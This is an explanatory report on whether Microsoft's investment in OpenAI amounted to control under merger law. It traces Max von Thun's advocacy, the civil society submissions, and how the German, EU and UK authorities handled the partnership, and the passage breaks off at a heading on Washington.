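# Max von Thun on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the case for merger review

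## What did Microsoft hold in OpenAI, and when does the law call that control?

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since July 2019. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that began as a nonprofit in 2015 and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, needed money and computing power. Microsoft had plenty of both, and by early 2023 it had invested about $13 billion. In return it got a claim on future profits, a licence to OpenAI's technology and a very large customer for its cloud business, but no ordinary shares and no seat on the board. That made the deal hard for competition authorities to review, because their power to examine a transaction often depends on one firm gaining control of another.

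Max von Thun has argued since 2023 that the authorities should examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. He runs the European side of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, from Brussels. His staff profile, the Open Markets Institute's *Max von Thun*, lists earlier work advising British parliamentarians on economic policy and businesses on technology and competition policy, as well as a postgraduate diploma in EU competition law. His job is advocacy, and he does much of it in newspapers and on policy sites. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, written a few weeks before OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, von Thun (2023) named three deals that he thought belonged at the top of the authorities' lists, including Microsoft's "considerable stake in OpenAI".

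### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. It said it did so because it expected to spend billions of dollars on staff and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and wanted to raise that money without giving up its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of the sum invested, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set a lower multiple for later investors.

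The nonprofit's board, not the investors, controlled the company. Investors signed papers accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

By 2023 the ownership chain had more layers, which Fortune (2024) also describes. The nonprofit owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit business. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and other investors, and below it was the capped-profit company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes Microsoft's stake in the capped-profit company as a minority economic interest. The nonprofit's board matters most for the question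 of control because it was at the top of the chain. At the start of November 2023 it had six members, three OpenAI executives and three outsiders, and Microsoft had no contractual right to appoint any of them.

### What the contracts gave Microsoft

The fullest public account of the terms comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, which obtained internal documents from both companies. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists investments in July 2019 ($1 billion), March 2021 (amount redacted at the companies' request) and January 2023 ($10 billion). It puts the total at $13 billion, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion.

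Two people familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would arrive as computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than as cash. OpenAI (2023) announced in January that Azure would remain its only cloud provider for research, for its own products and for the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. According to the CMA, Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI had to buy them. The main contract had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030, although the two companies loosened the exclusivity in January 2025.

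Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which shut out third parties but left OpenAI with identical rights. Under the 2019 contracts, only Microsoft was to turn the partnership's new technology into commercial products. The 2021 contracts let OpenAI do some of the selling too. After that, both companies could sell products built on the same models, subject to restrictions that the CMA mostly kept confidential. Each also owed the other a share of the revenue. Outsiders know little about the rates, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's reported share at roughly 20%.

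The licence had one large exception, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match or outdo people at most work. OpenAI's board, whose directors Microsoft could not appoint, had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. In theory, that decision would have ended Microsoft's access to one of the most valuable things it had bought. Since the restructuring of October 2025, an independent panel must verify any such declaration, as OpenAI announced at the time. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports a conflicting account from the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, where Musk's lawyer said that the 2023 contracts had extended Microsoft's rights to AGI. The CMA describes the 2023 licence as excluding AGI, and its description is the better evidence because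 it is drawn from the agreements themselves.

The deal gave Microsoft little formal power over OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 contracts also let it appoint one director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contracts dropped that right. But the contracts did provide for regular meetings between senior people at the two firms, and Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft could place 20 engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in court that this would have made one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

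### Where the "49% stake" came from

The 49% figure goes back to 10 January 2023, when Fortune (2023), citing the news site Semafor, described a deal still under negotiation. Microsoft would collect 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its investment. After that, it would have a 49% stake, other investors would have another 49%, and the nonprofit would have 2%. Two weeks later, Fortune's source said Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until repaid, up to a preset cap. The accounts differ on Microsoft's share before it was repaid, but both describe a division of profits.

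The percentages cannot have been votes, because the nonprofit ran the whole company even though it was to end up with only 2% of these returns.

Microsoft's 49% interest in OpenAI carried no votes, so Microsoft could not use it to choose the board. A spokesperson told Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*, that Microsoft "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was merely entitled to a share of its profits. If the 49% had been votes, the legal position would have been very different. Some owners of an ordinary company never vote. If the holders of 90 votes in every 100 take part, a bloc of 49 is a majority, and its owner can choose the board every year without owning half the company.

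The sums were larger than "merely" suggests. GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which Musk's lawyers produced at the trial, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. That cap was about seven times the investment, far below the 100 times offered in 2019 but still large. From 2025 it was to rise by 20% a year until Microsoft had received the full amount, a rate at which it would double in under four years. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay off every capped claim. Microsoft's $92 billion was about a third of that, rather than 49%.

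An investor with that much at stake has every reason to care how OpenAI is run. Merger law, however, asks what an investor can make a company do, and a claim on profits settles that only indirectly. The CMA's view is that a company may come to depend so heavily on one backer's money that the backer gains influence, or even control, without any formal rights. That has to be shown from how the two firms actually deal with each other. (The capped claim no longer exists. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft has held roughly 27% of the company in ordinary stock.)

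### Three levels of control in London, one in Brussels

Merger review is an authority's examination of whether a deal that joins two firms, or gives one control of the other, would harm competition. The authority must first establish that it may review the deal, and only then does it assess the harm. In UK law, the first stage requires a "relevant merger situation". Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control, the target's UK turnover or the two businesses' combined share of supply must be large enough, and the CMA must act within four months of the merger or of the material facts becoming public.

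UK law recognises three levels of control. The highest, legal control, generally means holding more than 50% of the votes, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy in practice without owning a majority of its votes. Policy here means the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial goals. Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to affect that policy without deciding it. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) says that a shareholding above 25% generally confers material influence, and that one of 15% or even less sometimes can. A supply contract can also confer it, and in AI cases the CMA looks at whether a developer depends on a partner for compute or distribution.

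An investor can also move from one level of control to a higher one, and each move can count as a new merger that the CMA may review, even if the investor has held the lower level for years. Microsoft has acknowledged having material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that acquisition passed long ago. The CMA could now review the partnership only if Microsoft later gained de facto control.

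The CMA says there is no "bright line" between the two levels, and that material influence can be weak or strong. The British government wants more certainty, so in January 2026 it proposed closed lists of the criteria that may count towards either finding. The Global Legal Post reports that the government confirmed the plan in May, with legislation still to come.

The European Union sets a higher threshold for control than the UK. Under the EU Merger Regulation, control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company through shares, contracts or other means. A European Commission spokesperson told Bass and Nylen that a deal must also change control on a lasting basis before the firms have to notify it. The EU has no equivalent of the UK's material influence test, which the legal publisher LexisNexis notes is well below the threshold most regimes use. The CMA can therefore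 review some partnerships that the Commission cannot.

An invented case shows the boundary of what the law calls control. A chain of bakeries buys all its flour from one miller. The miller has also put £5 million into the chain, in return for 40% of the profits until it has received £20 million. It has no votes on strategy and no seat on the board. The chain now plans to supply bread to a supermarket that owns a rival mill. The miller dislikes the idea and says it will supply no extra flour this year. The chain's directors put the plan off for six months. Then they borrow from a bank, find a second mill for the extra flour and sign with the supermarket.

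The miller had material influence. It cost the bakery half a year and some sleepless nights, but it did not get to decide.

Suppose instead that the bakery has no other mill within reach and no bank will lend to it. The directors drop the supermarket. The next year they take their plans to the miller before discussing them among themselves, and abandon whatever it objects to. The contract has not changed and the miller still has no votes, but it now determines what the bakery does. In the UK, that would be a step up to de facto control, which regulators could review. Under EU law, it might amount to decisive influence if the dependence was going to last. A shortage after one bad harvest probably would not be enough.

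Real cases tend to fall between these two and are hard to judge from outside. If the bakers shelve a plan, the miller may have forbidden it, or they may have changed their minds. The most telling evidence comes from occasions when the two sides wanted different things and one of them got its way. The law firm Macfarlanes makes a similar point in *Open and shut?*, saying that concrete examples of the other company acting against an investor's interests will be an important part of the investor's defence against a charge of de facto control. Microsoft and OpenAI had a very public disagreement of this kind in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft, and he was back in the job within days.

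## Why did von Thun call the partnership an acquisition in all but name?

Von Thun made his case against the partnership in an article for the website Tech Policy Press on 23 October 2023, 25 days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The article began with Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, another AI developer. In return, Anthropic committed to using Amazon's cloud and chips and gave Amazon's engineers privileged access to its models. Von Thun saw the same bargain in Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI.

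A start-up that wants to train a leading foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, on which others build products) needs far more computing power than it owns, and only a few companies can supply it. So the start-up gives its supplier access to its models as part of the bargain. If the supplier's own AI efforts fail, it can sell the start-up's technology instead. Von Thun described the tech giants as "effectively buying themselves an insurance policy".

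He compared these deals to killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a young firm to remove a future rival. He was using the term loosely, since the products in his examples, Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and Google's of YouTube, survived and grew enormously. But neither could any longer challenge its buyer as an independent company. He wrote that the AI partnerships "appear to be serving the same purpose", which is a claim about their effect on competition. He did not say in the article that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and his reasoning did not require it to. Merger law does require control, and most of the later argument was about this difference.

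Partnerships between big and small firms do not always stifle competition. Groza (2025), in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, points to the biotech industry of the 1990s, where the sociologist Walter Powell found that poorly connected firms grew more slowly. Four of the eight most valuable biotech companies of 1994 were among the eleven with the most research collaborations, though successful firms also attract partners, so the figures don't show which came first. Groza would worry little about AI partnerships that were non-exclusive and open to any start-up. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fails this test because its 2023 terms included an exclusive cloud contract and licence, though she questions whether such deals were ever meant to give anyone control.

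Von Thun also criticized the wider debate on AI regulation. He thought the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments governments had negotiated with large companies paid too little attention to the power of the firms involved. He warned that the giants could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction". He gave no evidence that the risk is improbable, but his case does not depend on that claim. A company can profit from talk about a real danger, and a market with three big suppliers is concentrated whether or not AI threatens lives.

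On 15 November the institute published a longer version of the argument in *AI in the Public Interest* (Open Markets Institute, 2023), which von Thun wrote with Barry Lynn and Karina Montoya. According to Iyer's (2023) summary in *The AI Supply Chain*, they calculated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft controlled more than two-thirds of a global cloud market worth $600 billion a year. In October von Thun had asked authorities to scrutinise the deals and intervene where necessary. The report was blunter and called for reversing the giants' efforts to control AI through mergers, investments and partnerships. He presented the findings in Washington the same day. Two days later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which added a new example to the debate.

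### Altman's dismissal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The directors had not consulted Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement, according to the CMA. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive and promptly tried to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

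On Sunday evening, 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI research lab as a Microsoft subsidiary. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a public petition threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Those figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk Murati gave at a Bloomberg conference. On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, confirmed that Microsoft would hire any of the employees who wanted to come.

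Iyer wrote that day that Microsoft "may have effectively 'acquired'" OpenAI. That reading was out of date by the evening, when OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, that the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley would resign, and that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join the board. These changes took effect on 29 November. But one of the four directors who had approved the dismissal stayed on, as Courthouse News noted, and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

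The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December. Von Thun told Reuters that day that authorities should "move quickly to investigate these deals, including unwinding them if necessary" (Open Markets Institute, *Microsoft, OpenAI tie-up comes under antitrust scrutiny*). TIME quoted him as saying that large firms had used such tie-ups to "co-opt and neutralize potential rivals" (Open Markets Institute, *Microsoft’s OpenAI Ties Face Potential U.K. Antitrust Probe*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took the opposite view. He said the observer was the only thing that had changed and called the relationship "very different" from Google's outright acquisition of the British laboratory DeepMind (Fortune, 2023). Von Thun's October article had listed both deals for scrutiny.

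In January 2024, von Thun again compared the partnership to earlier takeovers. He said in the Open Markets Institute's *Civil Society Groups Urge UK to Investigate Microsoft's Monopolistic Partnership with OpenAI* that tech giants had long used "strategic investments and acquisitions" to eliminate potential rivals, and that the partnership "should be seen in the same light". Of these statements, this one comes closest to calling the partnership an acquisition in all but name. The institute was more direct in its later comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, writing that such partnerships "act as de facto mergers".

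### From dependence to control

His January remark accompanied an 8 January submission to the CMA from the Open Markets Institute and six other groups, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Mozilla Foundation. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 also signed and hosts the text as *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024). On 30 January ten groups sent the European Commission a revised version, ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024). Von Thun's institute signed both, but the wording is the coalition's.

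The groups first pointed to OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money and computing. As OpenAI's only cloud provider, Microsoft could keep rival clouds from doing business with it and collect a steady income from its bills. Microsoft also appeared to have privileged access to OpenAI's technology and the ability to license it. In another sign of the firms' close ties, OpenAI had trained Codex, the model behind Microsoft's programming assistant GitHub Copilot, on public code stored on Microsoft's GitHub. The groups also told the Commission that Microsoft's new observer could attend OpenAI's board meetings and see confidential information.

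All of this would make it hard for OpenAI, the smaller company, to leave Microsoft. The groups also argued that Microsoft had used its position during the crisis over Altman's firing. Citing a New Yorker article, they said Microsoft pressed the directors hard to take Altman back, then offered jobs to him and the rest of the staff, which "effectively forced the OpenAI board to back down". They concluded that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings" on OpenAI's critical decisions.

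In London the groups said that Microsoft had "significant influence", which is not one of UK law's three levels of control. On a modest reading, this meant only the material influence that Microsoft conceded in May 2024. In Brussels they went further, writing that the crisis and other developments "strongly suggest" Microsoft had decisive influence, and that the Commission had to assess de facto control to settle the matter. This stronger legal language comes from the coalition. Von Thun used neither term in his October article or in the press statements that followed.

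The groups also suggested that the Commission could act under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between independent firms when they restrict competition. If the two companies were as separate as they said, their exclusive arrangements would be subject to that article. The more convincingly Microsoft argued that the partnership was not an acquisition because the companies were independent, the more it would expose itself to a case under Article 101.

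Some of the groups' questions show how little outsiders knew. They asked the CMA whether Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, whether any of the exclusive terms had an end date, and how OpenAI's price for computing compared with what other customers paid. It is a little awkward to claim that Microsoft controls OpenAI while asking what gives it that control. But a request for an investigation needs less evidence than a verdict does, and the questions were sensible.

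They also raised six competition issues. They asked whether OpenAI was free to compete for its own customers, and whether Microsoft was steering OpenAI's research away from what OpenAI would have done alone or with other backers. They also asked how much of the technology Microsoft would have to itself, whether privileged access would give Microsoft's products a lead that nobody could close, and whether Microsoft would make it difficult for OpenAI to supply other firms. The sixth issue was what they called a "reverse killer acquisition", in which the investor drops its own product because it can use the start-up's. They pointed to Cortana, a virtual assistant that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2023, and asked which of Microsoft's AI teams had shrunk since the partnership began.

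The evidence for a reverse killer acquisition is thin. Microsoft continued to develop its own models, including the Phi family, and in March 2024 it acquired assets from Inflection AI, another model developer. Microsoft might have built much more if OpenAI had not been available. The CMA never had to decide the issue, because it ended its inquiry at the question of control.

### The case that the firms stayed separate

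The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed intervention, replied to the same inquiry. In its *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership*, ITIF argued that the two firms still had their own governance and operations, and that Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board before or after the crisis. ITIF's best evidence was the dismissal. A board that could dismiss its chief executive without first calling its biggest investor was not taking orders from that investor, at least that Friday, though the decision lasted only four days.

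ITIF's argument about the statute was weaker. The test in UK merger law is whether two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct", and ITIF took the phrase in its everyday sense. Under the Enterprise Act, as Microsoft later conceded, material influence by one firm over the other is enough, even if both keep their own boards, offices and staff.

ITIF also denied that the partnership harmed competition. It said that Microsoft and OpenAI were not direct competitors and that outside developers could use OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, which had been open to anyone since July 2023. The first claim fits poorly with the CMA's finding that the two overlapped in developing models, distributing them and selling chatbots. The second is true but leaves out rival cloud companies. OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure, so those companies' customers could reach them only through Microsoft's servers.

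A harder objection for von Thun is that without a rich partner, OpenAI might never have become anyone's rival, leaving Microsoft with no competitor to neutralise. ITIF argued that OpenAI's models "likely would not exist as they do today" without Microsoft's support, and von Thun had himself written that "vanishingly few" companies had the resources to train such models. His side can plausibly answer that the money might have come from a backer with less to protect, or on terms that left OpenAI free to buy computing elsewhere. But neither side produced evidence about which investors were willing to fund OpenAI in 2019 or 2023, or on what terms.

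### What the companies' own documents showed

The CMA could read the two companies' internal documents, which the civil society groups could not see. Those documents do not support the idea that Microsoft directly put heavy pressure on the board. Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, and its only direct contact with the board was a handful of exchanges between one Microsoft executive and one director. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

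Microsoft still had considerable influence, and the groups were right that its job offers mattered. By hiring Altman and offering jobs to his colleagues, Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable, and the CMA accepted that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support. The groups were also right about why Microsoft was able to make those offers. Any wealthy rival could have offered salaries, but only Microsoft could also offer the staff a licence to the technology they had been building and the data centres it already ran on.

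They were wrong to give Microsoft all the credit for Altman's return. OpenAI's employees and executives organised the petition, and Murati was working to bring him back before Microsoft announced that it had hired him. She said in 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. Because Microsoft, the executives and nine in ten employees were all pressing for his return, the board's retreat doesn't show what Microsoft could have achieved by itself. Offering jobs to all the staff would not have helped Microsoft impose a chief executive they disliked.

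More evidence emerged in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. A court filing contained text messages from 21 November 2023 in which Altman, while negotiating his return, asked Microsoft's executives for their views on possible directors. Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof of influence over a board on which Microsoft had no formal role, GeekWire reported, while Nadella testified that Microsoft had not started the discussions. The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding a question of merger law. The messages fit the CMA's earlier finding that Altman had passed on Microsoft's opinions about the new board, but that they were not decisive. Still, many investors with no right to appoint a director would value being consulted on the choice.

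The premises about dependence have held up better than the one about the crisis. The CMA confirmed the exclusive licence. It also found that Microsoft could use its supply of compute to exert "a high degree of influence", even after the two firms had relaxed the exclusivity. OpenAI came round to something similar. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. (OpenAI was planning its restructuring at the time and complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use that as leverage too, so it had reasons of its own for stressing the point.)

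However, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft did not make it obedient. In the first half of 2023, it discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. That August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of its chatbot. Microsoft later cited the launch to the CMA as proof of OpenAI's independence, because the product was aimed at Microsoft's own customers.

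## How did the reviews in Germany, Brussels, London and Washington end?

Four authorities examined the partnership, and none decided whether it harms competition. The German, EU and British authorities each concluded that merger law did not allow them to review it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal antitrust agencies, carried out a study that could not have ended in a ruling. The British authority investigated in the most depth and found that Microsoft had far more influence over OpenAI than its formal rights suggest.

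### Germany

Germany's federal cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, finished first. Its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* dates the decision to 23 September. That was a month before von Thun's article for Tech Policy Press and eight weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the board crisis played no part in the decision.

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, first had to decide whether the link between Microsoft and OpenAI was a "concentration", the legal term for a deal that merger law covers. In Germany a material competitive influence is enough, so the threshold is closer to the UK's than to the EU's. The authority concluded in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest.

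But Microsoft had to notify the deal only if it also met the transaction value threshold. As LexBlog explains, the investment must exceed a set sum and the target must have substantial activities in Germany. OpenAI's activities there were not substantial until 2023. Microsoft had acquired its influence before then, so OpenAI's later growth did not create a duty to notify.

A company that strengthens an existing link with another can trigger a new duty to notify, and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 was an obvious candidate. The Bundeskartellamt looked at how the contracts and economic terms had developed and decided it could not assume the link had become stronger. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said the authority would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

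The authority added that because the two companies did not count as affiliated, their cooperation had to comply with ordinary competition law. The civil society groups made much the same point to the European Commission two months later, when they raised Article 101. In September 2024, in a separate case, the authority declared Microsoft "of paramount significance for competition across markets", according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceeding against Microsoft*. That status makes it easier for the authority to stop Microsoft's anti-competitive conduct, but it does not reopen the question of the investment.

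### Brussels

On 9 January 2024, after the board crisis, the European Commission said in *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* that it was checking whether Microsoft's investment "might be reviewable under the EU Merger Regulation".

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, gave the Commission's conclusion on 28 June 2024 in a speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. She said that the January 2023 investment, Altman's firing and return, and Microsoft's observer on the board had led the Commission to examine the relationship. After "a thorough review", it had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis. She did not discuss the evidence, so it is hard to tell from her speech how close the case was, or whether Microsoft had no control at all or had control that was not lasting.

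Vestager said that the Commission generally considered such partnerships good for competition, because they give small developers what they need to build AI systems. But she worried that exclusivity could entrench a strong company's position. The Commission could pursue exclusivity under its antitrust rules, which apply even when one firm does not control the other. It had sent formal questions to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok in March, and Vestager announced a follow-up request about the exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI. She did not name the recipients, but Fortune (2024) reported that the questions were going to Microsoft's rivals.

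A Microsoft spokesman welcomed the finding on control and said the company was ready to answer further questions, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. The Commission appears never to have announced the outcome of its inquiries into exclusivity. Within seven months, Microsoft and OpenAI had loosened some of the exclusive terms themselves, which may have resolved part of the concern.

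### An influence too old to review

The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023, the day von Thun urged authorities to move quickly, and announced its decision on 5 March 2025. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) lists a formal inquiry that began on 4 March 2025 and lasted one day. The CMA had done most of its work in the previous 15 months. Macfarlanes points to the large volume of internal documents that the CMA had to read and to a partnership that kept changing during that time.

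By then, the CMA had long missed the deadline for reviewing Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI, which it said began in July 2019. It could still review the partnership only if that influence had risen to de facto control.

The CMA had twice before decided not to investigate the partnership. In 2019 its mergers intelligence staff, who look for deals that may need investigating, saw no reason to examine Microsoft's first investment. AI was at a much earlier stage, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the same team a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

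Each of the CMA's decisions was defensible at the time. In 2019 the deal would also have had to meet the test for turnover or share of supply, which was unlikely for a laboratory with no British products. But the combined result was odd, because the CMA did not review Microsoft's influence when the investment was $1 billion and could not review it when the total had reached $13 billion. The German authority had reached much the same result under a different rule.

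The time limit also meant that Microsoft risked little by being candid. In May 2024 it conceded only material influence that the CMA could no longer review. If that influence had begun only in November 2023, the admission might have given the CMA a case. OpenAI, meanwhile, was still telling the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence.

### Money and the board

The CMA was mainly concerned about access to OpenAI's models, which customers surveyed for its separate cloud computing inquiry considered the best available. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it could withhold those models from rival cloud companies or from firms whose software competes with Office. It could also keep OpenAI from buying computing power elsewhere, and OpenAI was a potentially important customer for companies that sell the computing power to run AI models.

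The CMA first examined whether Microsoft's investment gave it such control. Microsoft's formal rights were weak, but internal documents showed regular contact with OpenAI's senior management and occasions when Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. Some of this evidence dated from the months before the 2023 agreements. The CMA also cited a strategy document that Microsoft's senior management prepared in August 2023. The CMA redacted what Microsoft wanted when it used its influence and how OpenAI responded, so outsiders cannot check how much that influence mattered.

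Later events, however, suggested that Microsoft had less influence over OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, and OpenAI's board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, with Altman the only executive among them. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Thrive Capital, which alone put in more than $1 billion. A group of banks also gave OpenAI a $4.4 billion credit line. The CMA concluded that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's money.

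The new investors mattered because an investor without votes gets much of its power from the possibility that it will stop funding the company, and that threat is weaker once others are willing to provide the money. But their arrival did not cancel Microsoft's two exclusive contracts.

### The computing contract changes in January 2025

Microsoft's strongest influence over OpenAI came from supplying its computing power. OpenAI's demand for computing had grown quickly, and for years it could buy only from Microsoft. The CMA found that this allowed Microsoft to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct (the details are redacted) had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds.

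OpenAI supplied some of this evidence after changing its position. In December 2023 it had stressed to the CMA that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial work. But its September 2024 submission was about Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. OpenAI still said that it wanted to honour the bargain Microsoft had struck when it first invested. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can choose its own research and still have trouble getting the chips to run what it develops.

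On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI committed to buying more from Azure. Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could use another supplier for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training models. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that proposed to spend an initial $100 billion.

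Microsoft kept its exclusivity over the API. OpenAI could train a model in a Stargate data centre, but a software company that paid to use that model through the API would still send its requests to Azure.

Eight days before the announcement, Microsoft had told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". The CMA said that the changes had important limitations, but that it had reached its overall conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute.

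The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, which leaves open what it would have decided a year earlier. It made no finding about the summer of 2023, when OpenAI could buy computing only from Microsoft and had fewer large backers. OpenAI needed more computing than it was getting, which was reason enough to change the contract, so the change doesn't show that Microsoft had control in 2023 and gave it up to escape review. But a long inquiry gives companies time to alter the arrangement under investigation, and Microsoft and OpenAI altered a central part of theirs.

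### The licence, and a verdict short of control

The CMA's third body of evidence concerned Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and the limits on how OpenAI could sell it. Most of this evidence is redacted, but two of the deals it describes are informative. One is OpenAI's collaboration with a Microsoft competitor, which fell through in 2023. The competitor appears to have built its product anyway, using OpenAI's API, so even if Microsoft stopped the collaboration, it did not prevent the competition.

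In the first half of 2023, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft later cited the resulting partnership as a sign of OpenAI's independence. But the CMA noted that Microsoft "seems to have been content" for OpenAI to make the deal, so the deal is weak evidence of what OpenAI could do over Microsoft's objections. OpenAI gave better evidence of its independence when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise to compete for Microsoft's customers and when it found other suppliers of computing.

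The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy and used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own. It did not find that Microsoft could determine those plans, because OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests on computing, investors and deals with third parties. Without a change of control, there was no relevant merger situation, so the CMA had no power to go further.

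Some observers thought the evidence supported a different conclusion. heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI* argued that a company able to decide who runs its partner clearly has de facto control. The CMA's finding that Microsoft could not decide this alone is a good reply. The article also reported that, at the government's wish, the CMA would stop using its broad powers to the full. The law firm Weil likewise discussed the decision in the context of planned legislation to curb those powers. The published reasoning contains no sign that politics settled the case. But there is no clear line between strong influence and control, so the CMA had room for judgement, and it made its decision when ministers wanted fewer interventions.

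Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) misleadingly reported the outcome as a clearance. The CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but it never decided whether the partnership had reduced competition in the UK or was likely to. It also did not decide whether OpenAI met the tests for turnover or share of supply. It wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, made the same point in a LinkedIn post, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

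### Washington

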